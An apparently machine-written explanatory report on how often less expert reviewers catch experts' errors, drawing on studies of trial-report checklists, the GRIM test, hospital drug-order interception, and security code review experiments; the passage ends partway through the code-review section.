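# Do less expert reviewers catch experts' errors? Evidence from code review, medicine and peer review

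## What it means for a less expert reviewer to catch an error

In most skilled work, a second person checks what the first has done before anyone relies on it, and the second person often knows less. A doctoral student reviews a professor's paper, a nurse reads a consultant's drug order before giving the dose, and a newly hired programmer approves a change by the engineer who designed the system. In this report, a less expert reviewer is someone with less training, experience or specialist knowledge in the subject than the person whose work they check. Researchers in software engineering, medicine and the study of science have measured how often such reviewers find real mistakes. More recently, AI researchers have run similar tests in which weaker models check the output of stronger ones.

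### Who checks whom

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it joins the shared code. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied the practice at Google, where developers made more than 20,000 changes each working day. The author sends the change to a reviewer through a web tool, the reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises or replies, and the reviewer approves. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. The tool suggests people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files, many teams rotate reviews, and teams deliberately add newcomers as reviewers, so seniority does not decide who reviews a change. An owner of the code has to approve it, but authors often own the files they edit, and then one reviewer of any seniority may be enough. The early employee who introduced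 review at Google told the researchers that its main purpose was to make people write code that others could understand, so a count of bugs caught measures only part of what review is for.

Journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, defines it as critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the editorial staff. The editor decides and need not follow the reviewers. Large computing conferences add levels of oversight. ICML, a machine-learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). There, 17,886 reviewers assessed the papers, 1,728 area chairs weighed the reviews and recommended decisions, and 251 senior area chairs supervised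 the area chairs. Some reviewers had submitted papers of their own, and the conference required them to serve.

Less experienced reviewers enter this system partly because there are so many papers to review. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, received 30,709 submissions in 2026 and uses about three reviewers per paper, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) had already warned that recruiting at this scale makes less experienced reviewers more likely, and that the existing pool may lack the background for newer topics. Other venues recruit juniors deliberately. The Mining Software Repositories conference gives each paper two regular reviewers and one early-career reviewer, and *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*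 (2026) recommends this scheme as a way to enlarge the pool. Of the 110 juniors the conference took on for 2025, 72% were PhD students, according to *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025). Trainees also help assigned reviewers write their reviews. The medical editors' guidance allows this if the reviewer acknowledges the help, while the NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids reviewers to pass a paper to a student and submit the student's review as their own.

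Hospital staff check one another mostly while doing their own jobs. Usually a physician orders a drug, someone transcribes the order, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, a nurse gives it, and someone then monitors the patient. The pharmacist and the nurse each have a chance at interception, which means catching an error before it reaches the patient. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Medication Administration Safety* (2008) adds that nurses and pharmacists who question an order can meet aggression from the prescriber, which may discourage them from asking the next time.

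### Three ways of knowing less

The people in these examples lack different things. A junior in the same field, such as a resident checking a consultant, has the same kind of training as the author but less experience. A reviewer from another occupation has different training. A pharmacist would not diagnose pneumonia but may know far more than the physician about how two drugs interact. An expert in another specialty, such as a statistician reviewing a heart trial or a physicist reviewing a paper on language models, has plenty of training and experience but lacks specialist knowledge of the subject.

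Each of these gaps probably hinders review in a different way. A junior learned from the same textbooks as the author and may share the author's blind spots. The junior may also need the author's goodwill, and so may feel the authority gradient (the difference in status that makes people reluctant to challenge a senior) most strongly. A pharmacist may see a dosing error that the physician overlooked, but may also query a sound order because they don't know the clinical reason for it. An outside specialist who reviews anonymously has little to fear from the author, but may miss problems that only an insider would know about. These are guesses based on how the work is organized, and the experiments test some of them much better than others.

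In *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, Feitelson reviewed studies comparing students with professional programmers and concluded that the two groups overlap widely and that status is only a proxy for ability. Still, there can be large gaps in how well people understand specific concepts. In one experiment Feitelson describes, 3 of 30 novices really understood recursion (a technique in which a piece of code calls itself), compared with 8 of 9 more experienced students. More than half of the novices seem to have mistaken it for a loop. A reviewer with that misconception would pass some broken code and object to some working code.

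### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Because a reviewer can go wrong in both of these directions, it takes two numbers to describe one. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. If a reviewer flags *a* real errors and misses *c*, and flags *b* sound items while passing *d*, then

detection rate = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

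false alarm rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*)

Medical researchers call the detection rate sensitivity, and they usually report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Researchers who test AI models as checkers often treat a correct answer as the positive case, so they call the detection rate the true negative rate. Either number is of little use alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

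A third quantity is the share of flags that are right, *a* / (*a* + *b*), which Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, carefully distinguishes from the detection rate. It depends heavily on how common errors are. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a medical test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. If half the people tested have the condition, 82% of the positive results are right, but if 5% have it, only 19% are. The same holds for a human reviewer. The expert who receives the objections sees this share, so a reviewer whose detection and false alarm rates stay the same will seem much less worth listening to when the expert makes few mistakes.

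False alarm rates are also hard to compute outside medicine. A mammogram either shows a cancer or does not, so sound items are easy to count, but nobody can say how many sound items a research paper contains. Researchers who study papers or programs therefore often use the number of wrong complaints per paper, or the share of complaints that are wrong, instead.

### From noticing to correcting

A tick on a test sheet corrects nothing. At work the reviewer has to notice the error and then say so, and the author, or whoever else has the power to change the decision, has to do something about it:

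errors corrected = errors made × share noticed × share voiced × share acted on

Each share is a fraction of the errors remaining after the previous step. For instance, the share voiced is the fraction of noticed errors that the reviewer mentions to somebody. With these definitions, the equation is true by arithmetic as long as all the shares describe the same errors. It can fail if the noticing and voicing figures come from different studies, because the errors that are easiest to notice may also be the easiest to mention.

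A reviewer can also suspect a sound decision, object to it and persuade the expert to change it for the worse. In an example with invented figures, an expert makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer suspects 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the sound ones, and voices half of these suspicions. The expert acts on 80% of the valid objections and 20% of the mistaken ones.

| Step (invented figures) | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions |
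|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 |
| Reviewer suspects an error | 6 | 18 |
| Reviewer voices the suspicion | 3 | 9 |
| Expert changes the decision | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The review corrects 2.4 errors and, if every change to a sound decision makes it wrong, introduces 1.8 new ones. This leaves the expert with 9.4 wrong decisions instead of 10. A reviewer who would score 60% on a written test has led the expert to correct 24% of the errors, although three quarters of what the reviewer told the expert was mistaken.

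Changing one figure at a time shows how much each one matters. If the reviewer voices every suspicion, corrections double to 4.8 and spoiled decisions double to 3.6, so the net gain rises from 0.6 to 1.2. A reviewer who noticed every error but otherwise behaved as before would get 4 of the 10 corrected. Halving the false alarm rate, to 10%, leaves corrections at 2.4 but cuts spoiled decisions to 0.9, which raises the net gain to 1.5, more than voicing every suspicion does. The expert's judgement matters most, because an expert who accepted every objection would correct 3 errors but spoil 9 sound decisions.

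Whether the review helps also depends on how often the expert is wrong. With 5 wrong decisions in 100 and everything else the same, the review corrects 1.2 errors and spoils 1.9 sound decisions. This reviewer does more harm than good if the expert makes fewer than about 7.7 wrong decisions in 100. So the better the expert, the more selective the reviewer has to be, or the better the expert has to be at telling good objections from bad ones.

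All of this treats a corrected error and a spoiled decision as equally important, but they seldom are. A mistaken query about a dose may take only a phone call to resolve, if the physician rechecks the order and keeps it, while a tenfold overdose can kill. A hospital can reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one such overdose, but a team that reviews changes to the wording of a web page has no reason to accept so many.

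### How researchers measure it, and what each method can hide

Most studies observe only one or two steps of the chain. The most common controlled design uses planted errors, which researchers deliberately put into a paper, program or prescription. Because the researchers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the detection rate. False alarms are harder to count, because a complaint about an unaltered passage may identify a real mistake by the original author. Planted errors are also limited to those an experimenter could think of and insert cleanly, and Feitelson points out that laboratory tasks in software research are often toy problems. Reviewers in these studies usually don't have to contradict a superior to report an error, so the design shows whether they notice errors but very little about what happens afterwards.

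Planted errors are also more frequent than real ones, which can raise the detection rate a good deal. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the test, though that difference could be chance. The clinic and the test session also differed in ways other than the rarity of cancer, but a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found the same pattern. People searching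 for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the trials, 16% when it appeared in a tenth, and 30% when it appeared in a hundredth. The radiologists were specialists, so the effect does not come from a lack of expertise, and there is no obvious reason why less expert reviewers would escape it. A detection rate from a test with many errors is therefore best read as the upper end of what to expect in ordinary work.

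Other researchers take real work and score the reviewer's flags against a reference standard, a judgement they treat as correct, such as the verdict of a senior panel, a biopsy, or the list of bugs that users reported after release. The errors are real and occur at their natural rate, but the result is only as good as the standard. Trevethan notes that medical researchers have increasingly dropped the phrase "gold standard" because of doubts about the validity of such standards. Code with undiscovered bugs counts as sound. Where the standard is the opinion of senior people, a junior who correctly flags an error they missed is scored as raising a false alarm, which is a serious defect in research on whether juniors catch experts' errors. The problem is acute in peer review. NeurIPS has twice given a sample of its papers to two independent committees, and Arbuzov and colleagues report that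 each time the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted, so even a very good reviewer would look mediocre when measured against either committee.

To test whether people speak up, which written tests don't measure, researchers stage scenarios in which someone playing the senior doctor makes a planned mistake, and they record whether the trainee objects. A trainee who says nothing may have missed the error, or noticed it and kept quiet. An interview afterwards can distinguish the two only if trainees remember accurately and admit what they did. Participants also know that they are in a simulation, where a strange order may well be a trap and a wrong objection won't affect them back on the ward. Researchers cannot measure a false alarm rate from a scenario that contains one mistake and nothing else of note.

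Incident records come from real wards with real hierarchies, but they include only errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. They can therefore be used to count catches but not to calculate a detection rate. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited charts at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had detected 580 of them, about 26%, and filed incident reports for 25. The same researchers watched nurses give drugs and saw 2,883 errors, none of which had an incident report. An older comparison across 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities, which the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises, found that observers detected 80% of the errors in giving drugs, compared with 7% for chart review and 1% for incident reports.

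Some errors that people point out are also missing from the records. A nurse interviewed for *Nurses’ perceptions of patient safety culture* described a colleague who gave a patient three full ampoules of morphine, 3 ml instead of 0.3 ml, and told the doctor. Neither of them filed a report. Conference reviews are similarly weak evidence, because a reviewer's recorded score may not reflect what the reviewer thinks. The NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

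## Errors that can be checked against a rule: trial reports, sums and drug orders

Some errors break a rule that anyone can look up. Guidelines list what a clinical trial report should contain, an average has to match the numbers it was calculated from, and most drugs have a known dose range. A reviewer who has the rule and the facts needed to apply it can find such an error without being able to do the author's job. Less expert reviewers should therefore do best on these errors. They often do well, but this depends on how exact the rule is and whether they can see the facts.

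### Missing items in trial reports

For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 people who had never refereed a report of a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get which treatment. Most of them (89%) were physicians. Each checked the first submitted version of one manuscript. The manuscripts had since appeared in 24 medical journals, and the researchers compared the recruits' checks with the reports of the journals' own referees, on average 2.5 per manuscript.

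The novices used COBPeer, an online checklist. It covers eight topics from CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and what harms occurred. For each topic, the reviewer checks whether the manuscript includes particular pieces of information, and a single missing piece makes the topic incomplete. A ninth question is whether the researchers switched the primary outcome. Researchers are supposed to publicly register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. If they later present a different outcome as the main one, they may have chosen it because the result looked better. To find a switch, the reviewer has to compare the manuscript with the register entry. The novices first practised on extracts from published trials, with feedback on their answers, and were then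 asked to spend at most 30 minutes on the manuscript.

Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who collect and combine the results of published trials, provided the reference standard. They called a topic incomplete only if the gap would hinder a systematic review. Across the eight topics in 119 manuscripts, they judged 385 items incomplete and 567 adequate. The novices flagged 330 of the incomplete items (86%), and the journals' referees flagged 76 (20%). The novices also wrongly flagged 222 of the adequate items (39%), and the referees 129 (23%). The primary outcome had been switched in 36 manuscripts. The novices caught 22 of these switches (61%) and the referees 4 (11%). In the other 83 manuscripts, the novices raised 19 false alarms (23%) and the referees 2 (2%).

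Dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate shows how informative a reviewer's flags are. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer flags incomplete and adequate items equally often, so an editor learns nothing from a flag. For incomplete reporting, the ratio was 2.2 for the novices and 0.9 for the referees. Because 40% of the items were incomplete, flags placed at random would have been right 40% of the time. The novices' flags were right 60% of the time and the referees' 37%, so the referees' flags gave almost no information about which items were incomplete.

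For switched outcomes, the ratio was 2.7 for the novices and 4.6 for the referees. This suggests that the referees' flags were more informative, but they raised only six, four right and two wrong. The 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.9 to 24, so the data don't show which group's flags were more informative.

| Item | Novices: detection / false alarms | Novices: ratio | Usual referees: detection / false alarms | Usual referees: ratio |
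|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% / 5% | 18.0 | 11% / 12% | 0.9 |
| Random sequence | 76% / 15% | 5.2 | 34% / 23% | 1.5 |
| Concealment of the next assignment | 82% / 28% | 2.9 | 8% / 12% | 0.7 |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% / 23% | 2.7 | 11% / 2% | 4.6 |
| Blinding | 57% / 24% | 2.4 | 20% / 16% | 1.2 |
| Results for each outcome | 94% / 44% | 2.1 | 33% / 35% | 0.9 |
| Definition of outcomes | 95% / 57% | 1.7 | 28% / 43% | 0.6 |
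| Flow of participants | 92% / 79% | 1.2 | 18% / 21% | 0.8 |
| Harms | 97% / 92% | 1.1 | 10% / 25% | 0.4 |

The novices did best on trial registration, which requires little interpretation. All of them had answered both practice questions on it correctly. They found 16 of the 18 manuscripts with incomplete registration details and wrongly flagged only 5 of the other 101. On harms, they flagged 113 of the 119 manuscripts, so their 97% detection rate is weak evidence that they could tell which manuscripts had a problem.

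The checklist probably explains part of the trouble with harms. COBPeer marks a topic as incomplete if one detail is missing, while the systematic reviewers forgave gaps that they could work around. But the novices had also struggled in training, where they got only 41% of the examples on harms and 32% of those on participant flow completely right. These two topics produced 107 of their 222 false alarms. Without them, the novices' detection rate would have been 82% and their false alarm rate 26%, close to the referees' 23% on the same topics. Dropping the worst topics after seeing the results makes the novices look better than they were, but it suggests that wording a few questions better could remove many of the false alarms.

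The researchers' main measure was how many of nine items each group classified correctly per manuscript. The novices averaged 6.39 and the usual referees 5.03. Someone who flagged nothing would have scored 5.46, because most items were adequate. The referees' score doesn't show that their reviews were worse than useless, because nobody had asked them to go through these nine items. Two epidemiologists read their reports afterwards and looked for any concern about each item, so a referee who noticed a gap but thought it too small to mention got no credit.

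The study cannot show what difference seniority makes, because only the novices had the tool, the training and a single task, and they knew they were taking part in research. The journals' referees had to judge the whole paper. To isolate the effect of experience, Chauvin and colleagues would have had to give experienced referees the same checklist or have the novices work without it. They did show that people with no experience of refereeing trials can take over one neglected part of the work if given a good checklist. They propose that juniors screen manuscripts for completeness before senior referees read them, and they want a randomized trial of this arrangement. They add that a journal's own staff could probably use the tool too. Some software teams similarly use checklists to look for security flaws.

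### Impossible averages and a faulty spreadsheet

Arithmetic provides stricter rules than a reporting guideline. The GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 20 people rate their mood with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their mean rating as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 20 = 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50. So the mean, the number of people or the description of the scale must be wrong, and a reader can discover this without the data or any knowledge of psychology.

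The test works only on small samples. With 20 answers, a mean can have only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, so a randomly mistyped mean has an 80% chance of failing. In general, the test detects about 1 − *N*/100 of random misprints, where *N* is the number of answers behind the mean. It detects half of them with 50 answers and none with 100, when every mean with two decimals is possible. If the researchers average several questions per person, *N* is the number of people times the number of questions, so a five-question scale given to 20 people has an *N* of 100 and the test can't detect any misprints.

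Nick Brown, then a doctoral student, and James Heathers introduced the technique in *The GRIM Test* and tried it on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 of those contained several. Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 of the articles and received 9 sets. All 9 confirmed at least one reporting error, and 3 of the articles needed extensive corrections. The cause of the impossible means in the other 12 articles remains unknown.

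An outsider can misuse even a rule this simple. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) draws examples of misuse from journal debates and from PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. A correct mean can fail the test if the authors forgot to mention a missing answer. If one of the 20 people in the example skipped the question, the mean comes from 19 answers, and 66/19 is 3.474, which rounds to 3.47. Rounding can also mislead a reviewer. Eight answers that add up to 25 have a mean of 3.125, which one program prints as 3.12 and another as 3.13.

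An impossible mean may also make no difference to the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of animal studies of an arthritis treatment, applied the GRIM test to the 11 studies that allowed it and found possible inconsistencies in seven. Leaving out all seven hardly changed the combined results. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes most inconsistent means to carelessness and only rare ones to dishonesty.

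A computer can apply these rules because they are exact. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that StatCheck, a program that recalculates reported significance tests, detected more than 83% of errors in validation studies, with a false alarm rate below 4%. Its detection rate was therefore more than 20 times its false alarm rate, compared with 2.2 times for Chauvin's novices on incomplete reporting.

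However, readers can check only the numbers that a paper prints, and some errors are in unpublished files. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which politicians in several countries cited to argue for cutting public spending. It reported that in 20 rich countries since 1946, economies had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result as coursework and could not. He wrote to Reinhart and Rogoff, who sent him their spreadsheet. He found that a formula meant to average 20 rows stopped after 15, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

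Herndon had training in economics but far less experience than the two professors. To find this error, he needed only the file and the persistence to keep going when his numbers didn't match theirs. In 2013 he published a critique with two of his teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, which put the average growth at 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3-percentage-point difference. Most of the rest came from years of data that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out and from how they weighted countries. For instance, one year of −7.6% growth in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years averaging 2.4% in Britain.

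Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error within days, but they defended the weighting and maintained that growth was still lower at high levels of debt. Herndon quickly won the point that anyone could verify, while economists continued to dispute the choices that mattered more to the result. The case shows that a student can catch such an error, but not how often students do. Nobody counts the times a student fails to reproduce a famous result for coursework and assumes the mistake is their own.

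### Drug orders that nurses and pharmacists stop

On a hospital ward the rule may be a dose range in a reference book or an allergy noted in the patient's chart. Nurses and pharmacists, who lack the physician's training in diagnosis, do catch errors, but it is hard to say what share. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, of which 66 million could be clinically significant. It concluded that staff probably catch many errors before they reach the patient, "but we do not know how many".

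The best-known figures come from 11 hospital units in Boston, five of them intensive care units, over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about errors and read every patient's record. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, counted 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. Physicians made 130 of these errors when ordering drugs. Nurses intercepted 55 of the 130 (42%) and pharmacists 8 (6%), a total of 63 (48%). The companion paper on the same 4,031 admissions, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), also gives 48%.

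Leape and colleagues also state that nurses made 86% of all interceptions. This is a share of the errors that somebody caught, including mistakes in copying and dispensing, not of all errors. Later writers have sometimes confused the denominators. The handbook of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, for example, cites the study as showing that pharmacists intercepted 70% of physicians' ordering errors. In the original, pharmacists intercepted 8 of 130 ordering errors, and 70% is the share of wrong-dose orders that anyone intercepted.

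The 48% figure could be too high or too low. Leape's team relied partly on reports from nurses and pharmacists, so some missed errors must be absent from the 130. But if a nurse questions an order by telephone and the physician changes it before the nurse writes it down, the catch is not recorded. For this reason, Leape and colleagues thought the real interception rate might be considerably higher.

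Later researchers looked for missed errors more independently and found that a smaller share had been caught. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which 539 were likely to harm a patient. The records showed that staff had detected 118 of the 539, or 22%. This is close to the 26% that Li and colleagues later found for potentially serious errors in Australian children's hospitals. Staff may have detected some of the others without noting it in the record, according to ISQua's summary of the Sydney study, of the same title. Both audits count catches by anyone, including other physicians, so they don't give a separate rate for nurses or pharmacists.

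One small study, of a surgical ward in a British teaching hospital, gives figures for pharmacists alone. In *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry*, Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues (2009) combined four ways of finding errors, including a later review of the patients' records. The ward pharmacist had found 48 of the 135 known errors (36%) before the ward introduced electronic prescribing and 30 of 127 (24%) afterwards. The record reviewers found 93 and 105. The totals imply that the pharmacist and the reviewers found at most 7 of the same errors in the first period. This may be partly because an order that the pharmacist has already corrected looks fine to someone reading the record later. If so, the pharmacist did better than the small overlap suggests. But two checkers who find such different errors have probably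 both missed many others, in which case 36% and 24% are too high.

| Source | Who caught the errors | Caught | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leape and colleagues | Nurses | 55 (42%) | 130 ordering errors that caused or could have caused injury |
| Leape and colleagues | Pharmacists | 8 (6%) | The same 130 |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Any staff | 118 (22%) | 539 prescribing errors likely to cause harm, found by audit |
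| Li and colleagues | Any staff | 580 (26%) | 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, found by audit |
| Dean Franklin and colleagues, before electronic prescribing | Ward pharmacist | 48 (36%) | 135 prescribing errors of any severity, found by four methods |
| Dean Franklin and colleagues, after electronic prescribing | Ward pharmacist | 30 (24%) | 127 prescribing errors of any severity, found by four methods |

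The audits are the better guide to serious errors, because the auditors searched for errors whether or not anyone on the ward had noticed them. The audits suggest that hospital staff catch about a quarter of harmful prescribing errors, plus an unknown number that they fix without recording the correction.

Studies of intensive care report higher percentages, but these don't measure the share of all errors that nurses catch. *Recovery from medical errors* (2006) reports that nurses in a 10-bed coronary care unit stopped 98 of 142 errors (69%) before they reached the patient. The other 31% reached the patient before staff limited the damage. The study counted only errors from which somebody had recovered, so it left out any that nobody noticed. It is more useful for showing how often nurses catch errors. Observers saw 86 recovered errors in 150 hours, more than one every two hours. Nurses who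 kept their own records reported far fewer. In a study by Rogers and colleagues, summarised in *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors*, 502 critical care nurses kept logbooks for 28 days, and only 184 of them noted any errors, 367 in total. In *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, a survey by Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010), nearly a quarter of the errors were potentially lethal.

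How much checkers catch also depends on how much time they have. Tully and Buchan (2009), in *Prescribing errors during hospital inpatient care*, recorded the errors that pharmacists at an 880-bed English hospital found on 38 randomly chosen days. The pharmacists reviewed 33,012 new orders and identified 3,455 errors, 54 of them potentially severe or fatal. On the busiest days they identified 40% fewer errors than at other times, and the number fell by 1.9% for every additional chart they had to check. Physicians are unlikely to prescribe better when the hospital is busy, so the pharmacists presumably missed errors they would have caught on a quieter day.

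In *Nurses’ Practice Environments, Error Interception Practices, and Inpatient Medication Errors*, Flynn, Liang and colleagues (2012) surveyed 686 nurses on 82 units in 14 New Jersey hospitals about four checking habits: comparing the drug chart with the patient's record at the start of a shift, finding out why the patient needs each drug, asking physicians to rewrite orders with improper abbreviations, and teaching patients enough to question a change. Each additional point on the 4-to-20 scale of these habits was associated with 0.19 fewer reported errors per 1,000 patient days, or about 13% of the average of 1.42.

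But the evidence is weak. The nurses rated themselves, and the hospitals counted errors from incident reports, which miss nearly all errors. Units with careful nurses may also differ from others in many ways. Flynn's team did not measure the share of errors that nurses intercepted, so their study cannot be added to the table.

### Which drug errors get through

Checkers are best at catching wrong doses. In the Boston study, nurses and pharmacists intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong-dose orders (70%), but only 28 of the 80 other ordering errors (35%). One physician ordered a gram of lorazepam, a sedative, instead of a milligram. A nurse who has given the drug before could question that order without a medical degree. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, pharmacists at a Saudi children's clinic said they find such errors by recalculating the dose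 from the child's weight and looking it up in a reference book. Wrong doses also made up 54% of the 2,564 interventions in *Description of pharmacists' reported interventions to prevent prescribing errors*, a study of a Riyadh hospital. But that count includes only errors that pharmacists caught, so it can't show whether they catch wrong doses more easily or just meet more of them.

Checking a drug order against the patient's allergies is equally simple, since it only means comparing two entries in a record, but the person checking often could not see the allergy entry. In Boston, nurses intercepted 10 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, and gave such drugs to five other patients. At one of the hospitals, as many as six people could record an allergy, in different parts of the chart, and the pharmacy knew only about those written on the order sheets.

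The same problem affects orders that are wrong only for a particular patient. A normal dose of potassium chloride looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the patient's kidneys have failed. Leape and colleagues noted that pharmacists sometimes lacked the laboratory results and clinical details they needed to stop such an order. The study's reviewers also judged that physicians had chosen the wrong drug or dose for the patient in 25 of the 130 ordering errors. No reference book gives the right choice in these cases, so a nurse or pharmacist who disagrees has to challenge the physician's judgement with their own, which many are reluctant to do. Leape's team don't say how many of these 25 errors were intercepted, but the low rate for everything other than wrong doses suggests that few were.

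Some wrong doses also get past everyone. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes 60 reported errors with chemotherapy. Doctors made 25 of them when prescribing or copying an order. All 25 reached the patient, and 18 were overdoses. Staff may not have reported the orders that a pharmacist or nurse stopped in time, so the true interception rate was probably above zero. Still, a dose that is correct in one chemotherapy plan may be an overdose in another, so a checker who knows the drug's usual range but not the plan has little basis for judging the dose.

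None of these researchers counted how often nurses and pharmacists questioned a correct order. So we can't tell how likely a questioned drug order is to be wrong, though we can make that judgment for trial reports.

Errors that nurses make when giving a drug almost always reach the patient. In Boston, staff intercepted 2 of 126. A later study of incident reports, *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, shows the same pattern, with most prescribing errors stopped before they reached the patient and most administration errors reaching the patient without causing harm. This has little to do with expertise. Several people handle a physician's order before anyone acts on it, but usually only the patient is left to catch a nurse's error, unless the hospital requires a second person to check the drug at the bedside.

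## Finding defects in program code

Some mistakes in a program break a rule that a reviewer or software can check mechanically. Many others are mistakes only because of what the program is for or how other code depends on the faulty part. To find these, a reviewer has to work out what the code does and imagine how it could fail. Experts should be better at this, but expertise can mean either general programming experience or familiarity with the code under review. A programmer with 15 years' experience may never have opened the file, while a junior who joined last year may work in it every week.

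Few researchers have asked junior programmers to review experts' code, so there is no good direct estimate of how many of an expert's mistakes a junior catches. Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which people with very different amounts of experience review the same code. If years of experience don't predict who finds a flaw, juniors should find it about as often as seniors do. But experts may make subtler mistakes than the ones experimenters plant. Project records also provide indirect evidence, because they show which reviewers caught real defects and which missed them.

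### Planted flaws in unfamiliar code

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). None found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more real ones simply because they flagged more code as vulnerable.

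*Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites this experiment as evidence that security review catches relatively little, and tests two possible reasons. Reviewers may recognize a flaw only if it looks like a familiar attack, or they may not be thinking about security at all. The researchers asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Most of the participants were working programmers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had written the code for the experiment, so none of the participants had seen it before.

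Each person received one of two versions of the program. One version put an employee number into a database command without checking it, so an attacker could type part of a command instead of a number and gain access to the data. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in popular culture. The other version did not check how many extra days of holiday an employee wanted to buy, so anyone who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and programmers can prevent them in much the same way.

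Of the 80 people who received the code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Only 14 of the other 66 found the problem with negative numbers (21%). The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did. Several people said they had been checking whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. The warning helped only if they could recognize the flaw, and 60 of the 146 people never found theirs.

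*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 150 people. The code they reviewed, 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, had two security flaws. It copied users' personal details into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers learned to break years ago. One group of reviewers got no special instructions, and three groups were told from the start to look for security problems. Of those three, one got no checklist, one got a general checklist with 22 items, and one got a checklist with seven items chosen to suit this code.

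| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt about security | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), including the first look |
| Negative number of days (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), including the first look |
| Personal details in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

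The 2022 paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws and all three instructed groups, the detection rate rose about 4.5-fold, from 12% to 54%. That is still a very large effect for a short instruction.

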